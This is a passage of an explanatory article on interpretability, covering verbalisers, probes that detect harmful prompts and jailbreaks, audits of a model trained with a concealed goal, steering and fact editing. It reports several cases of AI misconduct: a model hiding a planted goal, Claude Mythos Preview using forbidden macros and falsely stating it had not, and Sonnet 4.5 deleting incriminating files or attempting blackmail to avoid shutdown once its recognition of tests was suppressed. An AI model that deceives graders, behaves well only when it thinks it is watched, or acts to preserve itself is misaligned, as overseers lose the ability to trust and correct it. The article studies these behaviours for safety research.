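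The two halves of the autoencoder could develop a private code in which words don't have their usual meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the points in each description, paraphrasing them or translating them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the text's ordinary meaning. But a false statement can also survive translation. If the verbaliser names the same chronicle whenever a text concerns Korean history, the reconstructor can learn to associate that name with Korean history, in French as well as in English.

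### Whose knowledge is it?

A verbaliser is itself a language model, so its descriptions can include facts it learned in training. If an activation reveals that a text is about the United States, the verbaliser can add that the currency is the dollar, whether or not the model under study had represented that fact. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* on questions that earlier work had used to show that verbalisers succeed. For comparison, they gave the same language model the original text and no activations. The table shows average accuracy.

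| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbaliser trained with LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |

These questions can't show that a verbaliser reveals anything about a model's internal state, because they can be answered equally well from the input text alone. Another model could also reconstruct the input from a full set of activations, accurately enough to answer most of the questions about as well as the verbaliser.

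Li and colleagues then trained models on facts about imaginary people with invented foods, sports and countries, which the verbalisers could not know. Both kinds of verbaliser scored zero. When the facts were instead taught to the verbaliser and not to the model under study, the verbaliser answered correctly between 12% and 50% of the time, though the activations could not have contained the facts. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers may have been luck.

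More varied training seems to help. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the test by randomly assigning real foods and sports to imaginary people. When the input contained only a name, their oracles correctly answered about 14% of open-ended questions for the open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most answers were wrong, but the oracles had not seen the facts, so some of the information must have come from the activations.

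Another way to reduce the problem is to subtract one model's activations from another's. When two versions of a model read the same prompt, much of what their activations share comes from the prompt, and the difference mostly reflects how the versions differ. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied natural language autoencoders to differences between ordinary models and versions trained to hide a secret word. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models trained to hide one, and further training on differences improved the results for models not included in that training.

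Natural language autoencoders do not fully avoid this difficulty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all their tests of the descriptions. And when they audited a model with a planted goal, the verbaliser began as a copy of that model, so it may already have contained information about the goal. This hardly matters for an audit as long as the goal is found, but it matters a great deal for explaining a particular output, because the verbaliser's descriptions might mention the goal at a token where it played no part.

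### What the words miss

The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, but many concepts take several tokens. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", plants' response to day length. If the lens shows only "photo", a reader may think of photographs. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses the first token as a clue to generate candidate phrases, derives a direction for each phrase, and ranks the phrases by how well they match the activation. One can check that the ranking depends on the activation, and not just on the list of phrases, by swapping in a different activation and seeing whether the order changes.

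Silent arithmetic gives mixed results. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed the steps in the right order, with 21 reaching the top first, then 42, then 49. But in the swap experiments, number words gave the worst results. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them in a form that does not match the words for them.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examines sums that a model carries out while it writes only filler such as dots. In one task, DeepSeek V3 had to recall a number and add it to one given in the prompt. When the decoder failed to recover the recalled number, its top guess was usually another quantity from the same sum, either the number from the prompt (39% to 69% of failures) or the total (16% to 29%). The decoder was therefore picking up quantities from the calculation, but a person who did not already know the calculation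 could not have told whether a number was an input, an intermediate step or the result.

A natural language autoencoder normally reads just one layer, so the choice of layer also matters. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B trained on layer 24 revealed six secret words more reliably when given activations from an early layer instead. A version that reads 28 layers at once was better at finding both these words and a concept the researchers had injected at layer 12.

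Translating activations takes a lot of computation, which limits how many can be read. Training an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, not counting the warm start, and the system must then generate about 500 tokens to describe each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, so someone has to choose which ones to describe. They also suspect that models represent some things in a form that no verbaliser can express. For example, a model trained to misbehave when it sees a secret trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

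## Do internal findings predict what a model will do?

Most internal findings start when somebody notices an output and looks for its cause. For example, researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence with "Austin" already knew that it would. But a hospital or a bank needs to know what a model will do with cases that nobody has tried yet. Barez and colleagues count predicting behaviour among the field's aims, along with evaluating and controlling it.

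### Description, intervention and new inputs

People often confuse three claims about a prompt like the one about Dallas. The first describes what happened on that prompt, where features for Texas contributed to the answer. The second predicts that an intervention, replacing those features with features for California, will change the answer to "Sacramento". The third, which is much bolder, is that the model will reach its answer in the same way when someone asks in Welsh, names a village that few texts mention, or puts the question on page 40 of a contract. The third claim can be false even if the first two are true, because the model may handle those inputs differently.

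The evidence is strongest for predicting the effects of interventions. Researchers have repeatedly predicted which answer a swap should produce, and in the larger Claude models they were right on more than half of the trials. Descriptions rely heavily on the same experiments for support, because it is easy to invent a plausible explanation for an output one has already seen. There is much less evidence that internal findings predict what a model will do with new inputs. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict that an extra sentence about Mary would mislead GPT-2 small, but that was a small change to a familiar template. Models' own explanations help observers predict answers to new questions, but observers base those predictions on text, not activations.

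In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that researchers should test their understanding by making predictions that could fail. Researchers could look for the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively, or write inputs by hand that ought to fool it. The claim that a single direction in activation space controls whether a model refuses requests can be tested by removing the direction and checking whether the model then complies with harmful requests.

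Prediction doesn't always require an explanation. A doctor can use a fever to predict that a patient will get worse without knowing what is causing the fever, and researchers can similarly use a probe to predict a model's behavior without knowing what causes it.

### Probes as detectors

A probe may read information that the network never uses, but this matters less if the aim is only to raise an alarm. To build a detector, researchers take activations labelled for some property and fit weights w and a constant b so that, for an activation h,

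score = σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 for examples with the property and close to 0 for the rest. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They then choose a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. The model computes h anyway, so the detector adds almost nothing to the cost of running it.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained such probes to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training examples. These included harmful requests with jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying) and innocent tasks with harmful wording, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. The final test used different collections of prompts, two jailbreaks not used in training, and new innocent tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals.

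The researchers measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The plain probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones, which surprised them.

Researchers had expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to do better than a plain probe on unfamiliar prompts. They reasoned that a probe restricted to a few nameable features should pick up the concept of harm and ignore accidental patterns in the training examples. But a probe that used a single feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse than the plain probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

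One cause was that the autoencoder discarded information. A plain probe's AUC fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation. Harmful intent also may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. And an autoencoder can learn features for accidental patterns as easily as for meaningful ones; when it does, using only a few features does not protect against those patterns.

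The autoencoder's features did help the researchers notice that some harmless training examples contained questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. They removed this and other differences before training the probes. Otherwise, the plain probe might have learned to detect question marks and done worse on new prompts. Smith and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are useful for exploring data but unlikely to transform the field, and their team cut back its research on them.

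This was an unusually favourable test for a detector. The label recorded what the user wanted, whether or not the model complied, so the probe detected something in the prompt rather than predicting the response. A model's own deception is harder to study because researchers need examples they know are deceptive. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching open admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie, and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

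### When the behaviour is rare

The AUC does not depend on how common the behaviour is, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Let s be the share of bad cases that set off the alarm, f the share of good cases that set it off by mistake, and r the share of all cases that are bad. Then

share of alarms that are real = s r / (s r + f (1 − r))

Take a detector that catches 90% of bad cases and gives a false alarm on 1% of good ones. Over a million cases, it would do this:

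| Share of cases that are bad | Bad cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270,000 | 7,000 | 97% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to a detector's usefulness when the behaviour is rare. The detector in the last row classifies 99.0% of cases correctly, but one that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time while missing every instance of the behaviour.

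This problem can occur even with an AUC of 0.999. Suppose one harmless prompt in a thousand scores higher than every harmful prompt, and all the other harmless prompts score lower than every harmful one. The AUC is exactly 0.999. But if only 100 prompts in a million are harmful, someone checking prompts from the highest score down would read about 1,000 harmless ones before finding a harmful one.

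Such a detector can still be useful. The one in the table reduces a million cases to about 10,000, which a slower, more careful system can then examine. But one alarm is not enough evidence to ban a user or conclude that a model is deceptive.

### Finding a goal that someone has planted

A detector needs examples of the behaviour, so somebody has to know what to look for, and investigators auditing a model may not. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and tested whether other investigators could discover it.

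The goal involved reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training in place of human judges. Marks and colleagues first trained a version of Haiku on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 odd preferences. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes that include chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

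The model also acted on preferences that this training had never rewarded, so its goal was more general than a list of habits. An auditor who discovered that goal could predict behaviour that nobody had yet observed, which would be hard to do from the chocolate habit alone.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data, and prompts designed to expose the behaviour. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the goal. This shows that access helped, but not how much examining activations contributed, because the successful teams could also search data that contained the invented documents.

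Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe. The agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have served partly as an indirect way to search for those documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit in 2026 with natural language autoencoders. They trained these and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original experiment. In each run, it could converse with the model and use some combination of the other tools before submitting a report. To win, the auditor had to show in its report that the model knew about biases in reward models as a documented phenomenon,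 and listing strange habits was not enough.

Agents with natural language autoencoders could win without access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations, and found one describing this as a known reward-model bias. The descriptions also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition. They had features for particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected those habits.

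Simple searching worked best when agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents. These agents usually searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. The descriptions added nothing in this condition. Agents with more data did worse because they assumed the fault came from later training and mostly searched the data from that stage.

The result has some weaknesses as a test of the tool. The researchers read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained the autoencoder on a layer two thirds of the way through, the descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The verbaliser, a copy of the audited model, may also have already contained information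 about the fictitious study. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. This change was justified because the earlier rules had undervalued such evidence, but it favoured the kind of tool they were testing.

The descriptions also did not significantly increase the number of strange habits the agents found. They helped the agents explain habits they had already seen more than they helped them discover new ones.

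### Why a planted goal may be easier to find

The model with the planted goal had been trained on many documents that named and described reward-model bias in plain English, so a tool that turns activations into English could find suitable words for that goal. A goal that arose gradually because certain behaviour happened to earn high scores might not match any phrase that anyone has written, and no document in the training data would reveal it.

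The agents also had instructions to find the underlying cause of the model's misalignment, so they knew there was one. The goal affected dozens of topics, so they had many chances to notice a symptom. An auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether there was nothing to find or the audit missed it. If the auditor does find a plausible goal, there is no known answer to check it against, which makes a false alarm as much of a danger as a miss.

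Still, planted goals can be harder to find in one respect. Marks and colleagues trained their model to conceal what it was doing, while a tendency that arises by accident may be quite open. Natural language autoencoders also helped find a real fault in training, the mismatched translations that made Claude Opus 4.6 answer English prompts in Russian. But the researchers already knew where to look from the model's odd behaviour.

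### A test on web agents

Planted goals are artificial, and so are most of the tasks on which researchers have traced circuits. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (November 2026), Aghzal, Geva and colleagues tried the standard methods on a fault that arises in practice. Their agent (a model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools or websites) was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that had to complete tasks on live websites. At each step, it received a list of the actions available on the page, and it sometimes chose one that wasn't on the list. When it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax, for example, it tried to type into an unlisted search box instead of clicking the correct link, which was marked "Shop".

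Of the 2,071 actions the researchers collected from 300 tasks, 32.6% were hallucinated in this way. Many of these referred to things like "Search" or "Find", as though the model's plan did not depend on what the page allowed.

A simple probe predicted hallucinated actions from the model's layer 18 activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Its AUC was 0.80 on tasks that it had not seen in training, which means that it would score a random hallucinated action above a random valid one four times out of five. Unlike the detection of harmful prompts, this is a forecast of behaviour, but it is much less accurate. The result may also be partly due to the page itself, since this particular mistake is more likely on a page without a search box.

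The researchers then used a probe's direction to alter the model's activations as it began to specify the page element. This corrected up to 85% of the hallucinated actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into hallucinations. At those rates, the number of hallucinations in 1,000 actions would fall from 326 to about 96. That is a large improvement, but any action on the list counts as valid, even if it is the wrong step for the task.

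Whether the intervention helps also depends on how often the model hallucinates. If only 5% of actions were hallucinated, the same intervention would correct about 42 hallucinations in every 1,000 actions and create about 66. It corrects more than it creates only when more than about 7.6% of actions are hallucinated.

Both results depended on the prompt's layout. When the researchers presented the available actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a common data format, the probe became much less accurate and the intervention lost much of its effect, even though the websites and tasks were the same. The probe had evidently learned something about both the format and the mistake. The contrast with the near-perfect detector of harmful prompts suggests that researchers can't tell whether a probe will work on unfamiliar inputs without testing it on the kind of change they expect.

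### What the analysis could not explain

The probe did not show why the model made the mistake, and attempts to find a circuit mostly failed. Aghzal and colleagues disrupted attention heads one at a time and multiplied the output of single MLPs by ten. Some of these changes made the model hallucinate, but the hallucinations were strings of nonsense characters. The model's natural mistakes are sensible requests for things that don't exist, so the experiments probably broke the model in a different way.

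Changing several components together did little better. The best combination strengthened every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of three MLPs. It corrected 8.9% of hallucinations and spoiled 2.4% of valid actions. Extending the change to the heads in layer 27 corrected only 5.9% of hallucinations and spoiled 27.6% of valid actions. These components help keep the model to the list, but they are far from the whole mechanism.

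Activation patching showed that the list of actions affects the model's choice, but not which property of the list makes it choose wrongly. The cause also varied from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same page element earlier in the task. When the researchers scrambled the list in those steps, the model could still get the element from the record of its previous actions. Two identical actions can therefore have different causes, and a circuit for one would not explain the other.

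Patching also needs closely matched prompts, but two steps on live websites differ in the page, the task and everything the agent has done so far. The researchers tried to create matching pairs by deleting the valid action the model had chosen. The model then hallucinated only 38% of the time, and after one step the two runs differed too much to compare. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not help, because the features that best separated hallucinated from valid actions were mostly unrelated to the mistake.

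The study is an unusually clear case of prediction without explanation. The researchers could predict many of the failures and prevent most of them, at least in the original format, without knowing how they came about. But this is one fault in one small model, so it doesn't show that agents can't be explained. Larger models have made the same kind of mistake on websites, although nobody knows whether the cause is the same.

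### How much internal evidence counts before release

Developers already use internal evidence when they assess their own models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% in Anthropic's tests, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, when researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases. This intervention showed that the 0% result was not a reliable forecast of the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

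The 8% figure is not a reliable forecast either. Altering activations can cause misbehaviour as a side effect, and it is hard to show that the model would have behaved the same way if it had simply believed the situation was real. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers only needed to understand the model well enough to see what the test had failed to measure.

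Internal evidence can also reveal misconduct that a reader of the output might miss. One of Claude Mythos Preview's training tasks prohibited macros, which are shortcuts in code. The model used one anyway and added a line to the program declaring that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce descriptions of its activations that refer to misleading whoever graded the work, although nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader. This is a valuable clue about one response, but it doesn't show how often the model would do the same for a customer.

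A developer deciding whether to release a model has to make that broader judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and has gone undetected. It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to produce misalignment, the details of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. Evidence from activations would naturally belong in the assessment, as it did for Opus 4.6. Anthropic says that the assessment alone makes such misalignment "unlikely", and that only all four grounds together support "very unlikely". The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

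METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

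The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their judgement covers the whole case for safety, not interpretability in particular, but nothing in the report, including the interpretability evidence, persuaded them that hidden misalignment was absent. They were reassured mostly by what the models could not yet do, and that reason weakens as models become more capable.

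## Can internal findings be used to change what a model does?

Aghzal and colleagues corrected their web agent's mistakes by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations as it runs. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so the user can stop steering at any time.

### Adding a vector

To build a steering vector, researchers usually collect two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as formal and informal letters. They record the model's activations at one layer and subtract one average from the other:

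v = average activation on formal letters − average activation on informal letters

As the model writes, they add the vector to the activation h at that layer with strength α, as in concept injection:

h → h + αv

A negative α pushes the model the other way.

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, one for formality and one for how much the text concerns invoices. If formal letters average (5, 3) and informal ones (1, 3), the steering vector is the difference, (4, 0). A user asks for a note about an invoice, and the activation is (0, 3). Adding the vector with α = 1 gives (4, 3), which is more formal and still about invoices. But a transformer rescales the stream before each layer uses it. If it rescales to a length of 1, the invoice number is 1 without steering, 0.6 with α = 1, and 0.07 with α = 10, where the stream was (40, 3) before rescaling. At α = 10, the note would be extremely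 formal but contain almost nothing about the invoice.

The vector also includes any other difference between the two sets. If the formal letters had been about invoices more often and averaged (5, 4), the vector would be (4, 1), and steering would push every letter towards invoices.

Researchers therefore have to find a workable strength by trial and error. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes trying strengths between −1 and 1 on several open models and recording the strength at which each model's output first became empty or garbled.

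### Steering compared with asking

A simpler way to get a formal letter is to ask for one. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two approaches on 500 concepts. They tried to make two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 work each concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

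score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The researchers combined three ratings into one score. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero. For each concept, they chose the best of 14 strengths using half the instructions and scored it on the other half. They also measured how well most of the methods could detect the concept in a text.

| Method | Steering score (out of 2) | Detection (AUC) |
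|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Vector trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Probe direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting beat steering by a wide margin, and the margin was larger in the larger model. Increasing the steering strength made the model worse at following instructions with every steering method.

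The probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering, because a good direction for detecting a concept can be a bad one for steering. Suppose the first number in an activation is s + n and the second is n, where s is the concept and n is unrelated variation. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves s, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept affects only the first number. Steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second, which changes something unrelated. The difference of averages gives (1, 0), the right direction for steering.

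Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found the same pattern when they trained an image classifier to ignore the backgrounds of bird photographs. Accuracy on the group of photographs it classified least accurately was about 90% with the difference of averages and about 80% with a probe's direction.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because their features were poorly labelled. They relabelled the features by matching them to tags from posts on Stack Exchange forums. On several forums, the relabelled features steered about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. Well-labelled features can evidently steer a model, but this doesn't help someone whose concept has no good feature. Jørgensen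 and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than in products.

### Which features will steer

Even an accurate label may not show whether a feature affects the output. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers described two features that are active when a model reads "What is the color of grass?" Both respond to text about green and promote the word "green". Suppressing one changed the model's answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

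The two features had different effects because they connect to different later features. The ineffective feature fed into features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, and the effective one into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The researchers therefore predicted that the ineffective feature would matter if the question asked for green's hexadecimal code. Suppressing it on that question changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

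The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group. On a scale where 0 means it always ranked the right feature first and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.446 using the standard descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw the downstream connections. The gain is modest, the test was small, and the researchers present the work as preliminary. Still, the result suggests that tracing helps with steering, because a feature's connections indicate what it does, while its label only describes when it is active.

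### Finding a fact and editing it

Steering pushes a model in a general direction, but someone who finds a single false belief in a model may want to replace only that belief. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used activation patching to look for where GPT models store facts such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. They added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which stopped the model from answering "Seattle". Restoring the original outputs of the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the name recovered much of the probability of "Seattle". They concluded that these MLPs store the fact and edited the weights of one of them.

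The edit treats a weight matrix W in the MLP as a lookup table. An activation k acts as a key that identifies the Space Needle, and Wk is what the table returns. To make it return v* instead, one can change the matrix to

W′ = W + (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

W′k now equals v*. But if the Space Needle's key is (1, 0) and another landmark's key is (0.6, 0.8), the edit also unintentionally applies 60% of the same change to the other landmark. Meng and colleagues reduced this interference with a version of the formula that accounts for which keys are common.

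The edits worked, but this was weaker evidence than it seemed that the search had found where the model stored the fact. As Hase and colleagues point out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a successful edit doesn't show that the location is necessary or that it is the best place to edit. They found that the strength of the evidence that a layer stored a fact did not predict how well an edit there would work, and that other layers were often just as good or better. The same problem affects many earlier studies, which checked a claimed location by editing there and seeing whether the output changed.

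The structure of a transformer makes this less surprising, because every layer adds to the same stream. An edit in an early layer can add "Rome" before the usual layer adds "Seattle", and an edit in a late layer can outweigh "Seattle" afterwards. Restoring activations tests which route the information takes in the unedited model, while an edit only has to be made somewhere that can affect the output.

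Later studies tested whether editing a fact also changes what follows from it. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Rome should also place it in Italy. The RippleEdits benchmark tests this with 5,000 edits and six kinds of consequence. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that change weights scored below 50% on it, and methods that use the prompt did better. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) similarly reports that both kinds of editing usually changed the fact itself, but that models, especially smaller ones, did much worse when they had to reason from it in several steps.

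### Information that survives removal

Making a model stop using something is even harder. Fel and colleagues studied image classifiers trained on photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird, so a classifier could succeed by using the background. One apparent remedy is to find the direction that represents the background and delete it from every activation.

If training continues after the deletion, the network can learn to represent the background somewhere else. Fel and colleagues proved this for a simple linear network. The deleted direction stays empty because no training signal passes through it. But the background still helps predict the label, so from the first step, training starts to encode it along the directions the output already depends on.

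The information can also take a form that no linear probe can detect. Suppose two numbers in an activation are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for a land background, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for water. Both backgrounds average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them, but multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for land and −1 for water. A later layer can do the equivalent of that multiplication. Fel and colleagues found that the background had survived in roughly this way in one of their classifiers, and a nonlinear probe recovered it with an AUC of 0.842. So if a probe finds nothing after a deletion, that is weak evidence that the information is gone.

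### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Prompting works better than steering when the desired behaviour can be requested directly. Prompting is much less useful for stopping a model from recognising a test, because telling the model that a situation is real might itself look suspicious. Using steering for this purpose produced what is probably the most useful practical result so far.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 scenarios in which the model works as an assistant at a company and discovers a chance to misbehave in its own interest. In one, it can delete evidence against itself during a maintenance period when nobody is recording its actions. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but in over 80% of scenarios it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

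Anthropic's researchers tried suppressing 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four came from a single pair of prompts. For example, the researchers took the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted the activation at the end of the same sentence with "fictional" changed to "real". They steered against each vector at every token, adjusted the strength by trial and error to get a large effect without ruining the text, and discarded garbled transcripts.

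Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. With some of them, the model also began to misbehave, in 8% to 9% of scenarios at most. Most of the vectors gave between 0% and 5%. The effect was smaller or absent on two other sets of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misbehaves, unsteered | Misbehaves, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances to act in its own interest | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% |
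| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Without any steering, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the first set and over 40% of the second, so Sonnet 4.5 still behaved better than its predecessor even under suppression. A version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training reacted more strongly to suppression and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounts for part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but that the model had also improved. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that recognising tests partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025).

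### Did the steering itself cause the misbehaviour?

Anthropic's researchers also suppressed ten random features at the same strength, to check whether any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often, but it never misbehaved. This is good evidence that the chosen directions mattered. The comparison is less exact for the four vectors from paired prompts, because the researchers matched the size of the random features to the other chosen features, not to these vectors.

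A harder problem is that the vectors may contain something besides the recognition of tests. If a vector were half "this is a test" and half "behave ethically", suppressing it would cause misbehaviour even in a model that had never noticed a test. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad conduct, but it can't rule it out. A vector's name can also be misleading. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, steering towards sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering towards scheming did.

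Steering could also have impaired the model's judgement. In one steered transcript, Sonnet 4.5 deleted incriminating files without writing any reasoning about the deletion. Unsteered models that misbehave in such scenarios usually write some reasoning about what they are doing. Anthropic suggests that the model may simply have taken every available action, or that the steering had damaged its reasoning. Discarding garbled transcripts would not remove cases like this.

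Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test with a different method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used the Jacobian lens to find directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark", and removed these from Sonnet 4.5's activations in the blackmail scenario. The share of runs in which the model's written reasoning called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. In most of the other 167 runs, the model declined because blackmail is wrong, and its reasoning treated the threat of shutdown as real. Since two methods of finding the directions gave similar results, it is less likely that one badly chosen vector was responsible.

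Other models have not shown the effect. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing evaluation awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B left its rate of self-preserving answers nearly unchanged. In Qwen3-30B, the rate fell from 33.2% to 22.4% when the researchers suppressed awareness, and to 27.0% when they increased it. If awareness affected the answers, suppressing and increasing it should move the rate in opposite directions. Both lowered it, which suggests that the drop in Qwen came from the disturbance itself or from chance. Anyone who repeats Anthropic's experiment on a new model therefore needs to steer in both directions and also along random ones.

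Developers still need the method because models have become more likely to recognize tests. Anthropic reports that its later model Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, though so far with "only modest behavioral effects".

### Rewarding a model for what a probe reads

Steering has to be applied whenever the model runs, whereas training can make a change permanent. Internal signals can guide that training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used these signals to reduce hallucinations (false claims made with apparent confidence) in Google's Gemma 3 12B.

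One system uses a probe to find the factual claims in a model's text and another to estimate whether each claim is false. When a claim looks false, the system prompts the model, in a separate conversation, to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes score the reply, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. The probes were trained on judgements from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web. Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini.

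The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of that reduction, 35 percentage points came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which made it hallucinate less in the text that followed. The corrections themselves accounted for another 13 points, and only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Gemma without this training, using the same probes and inserted corrections, achieved a reduction of about 31%.

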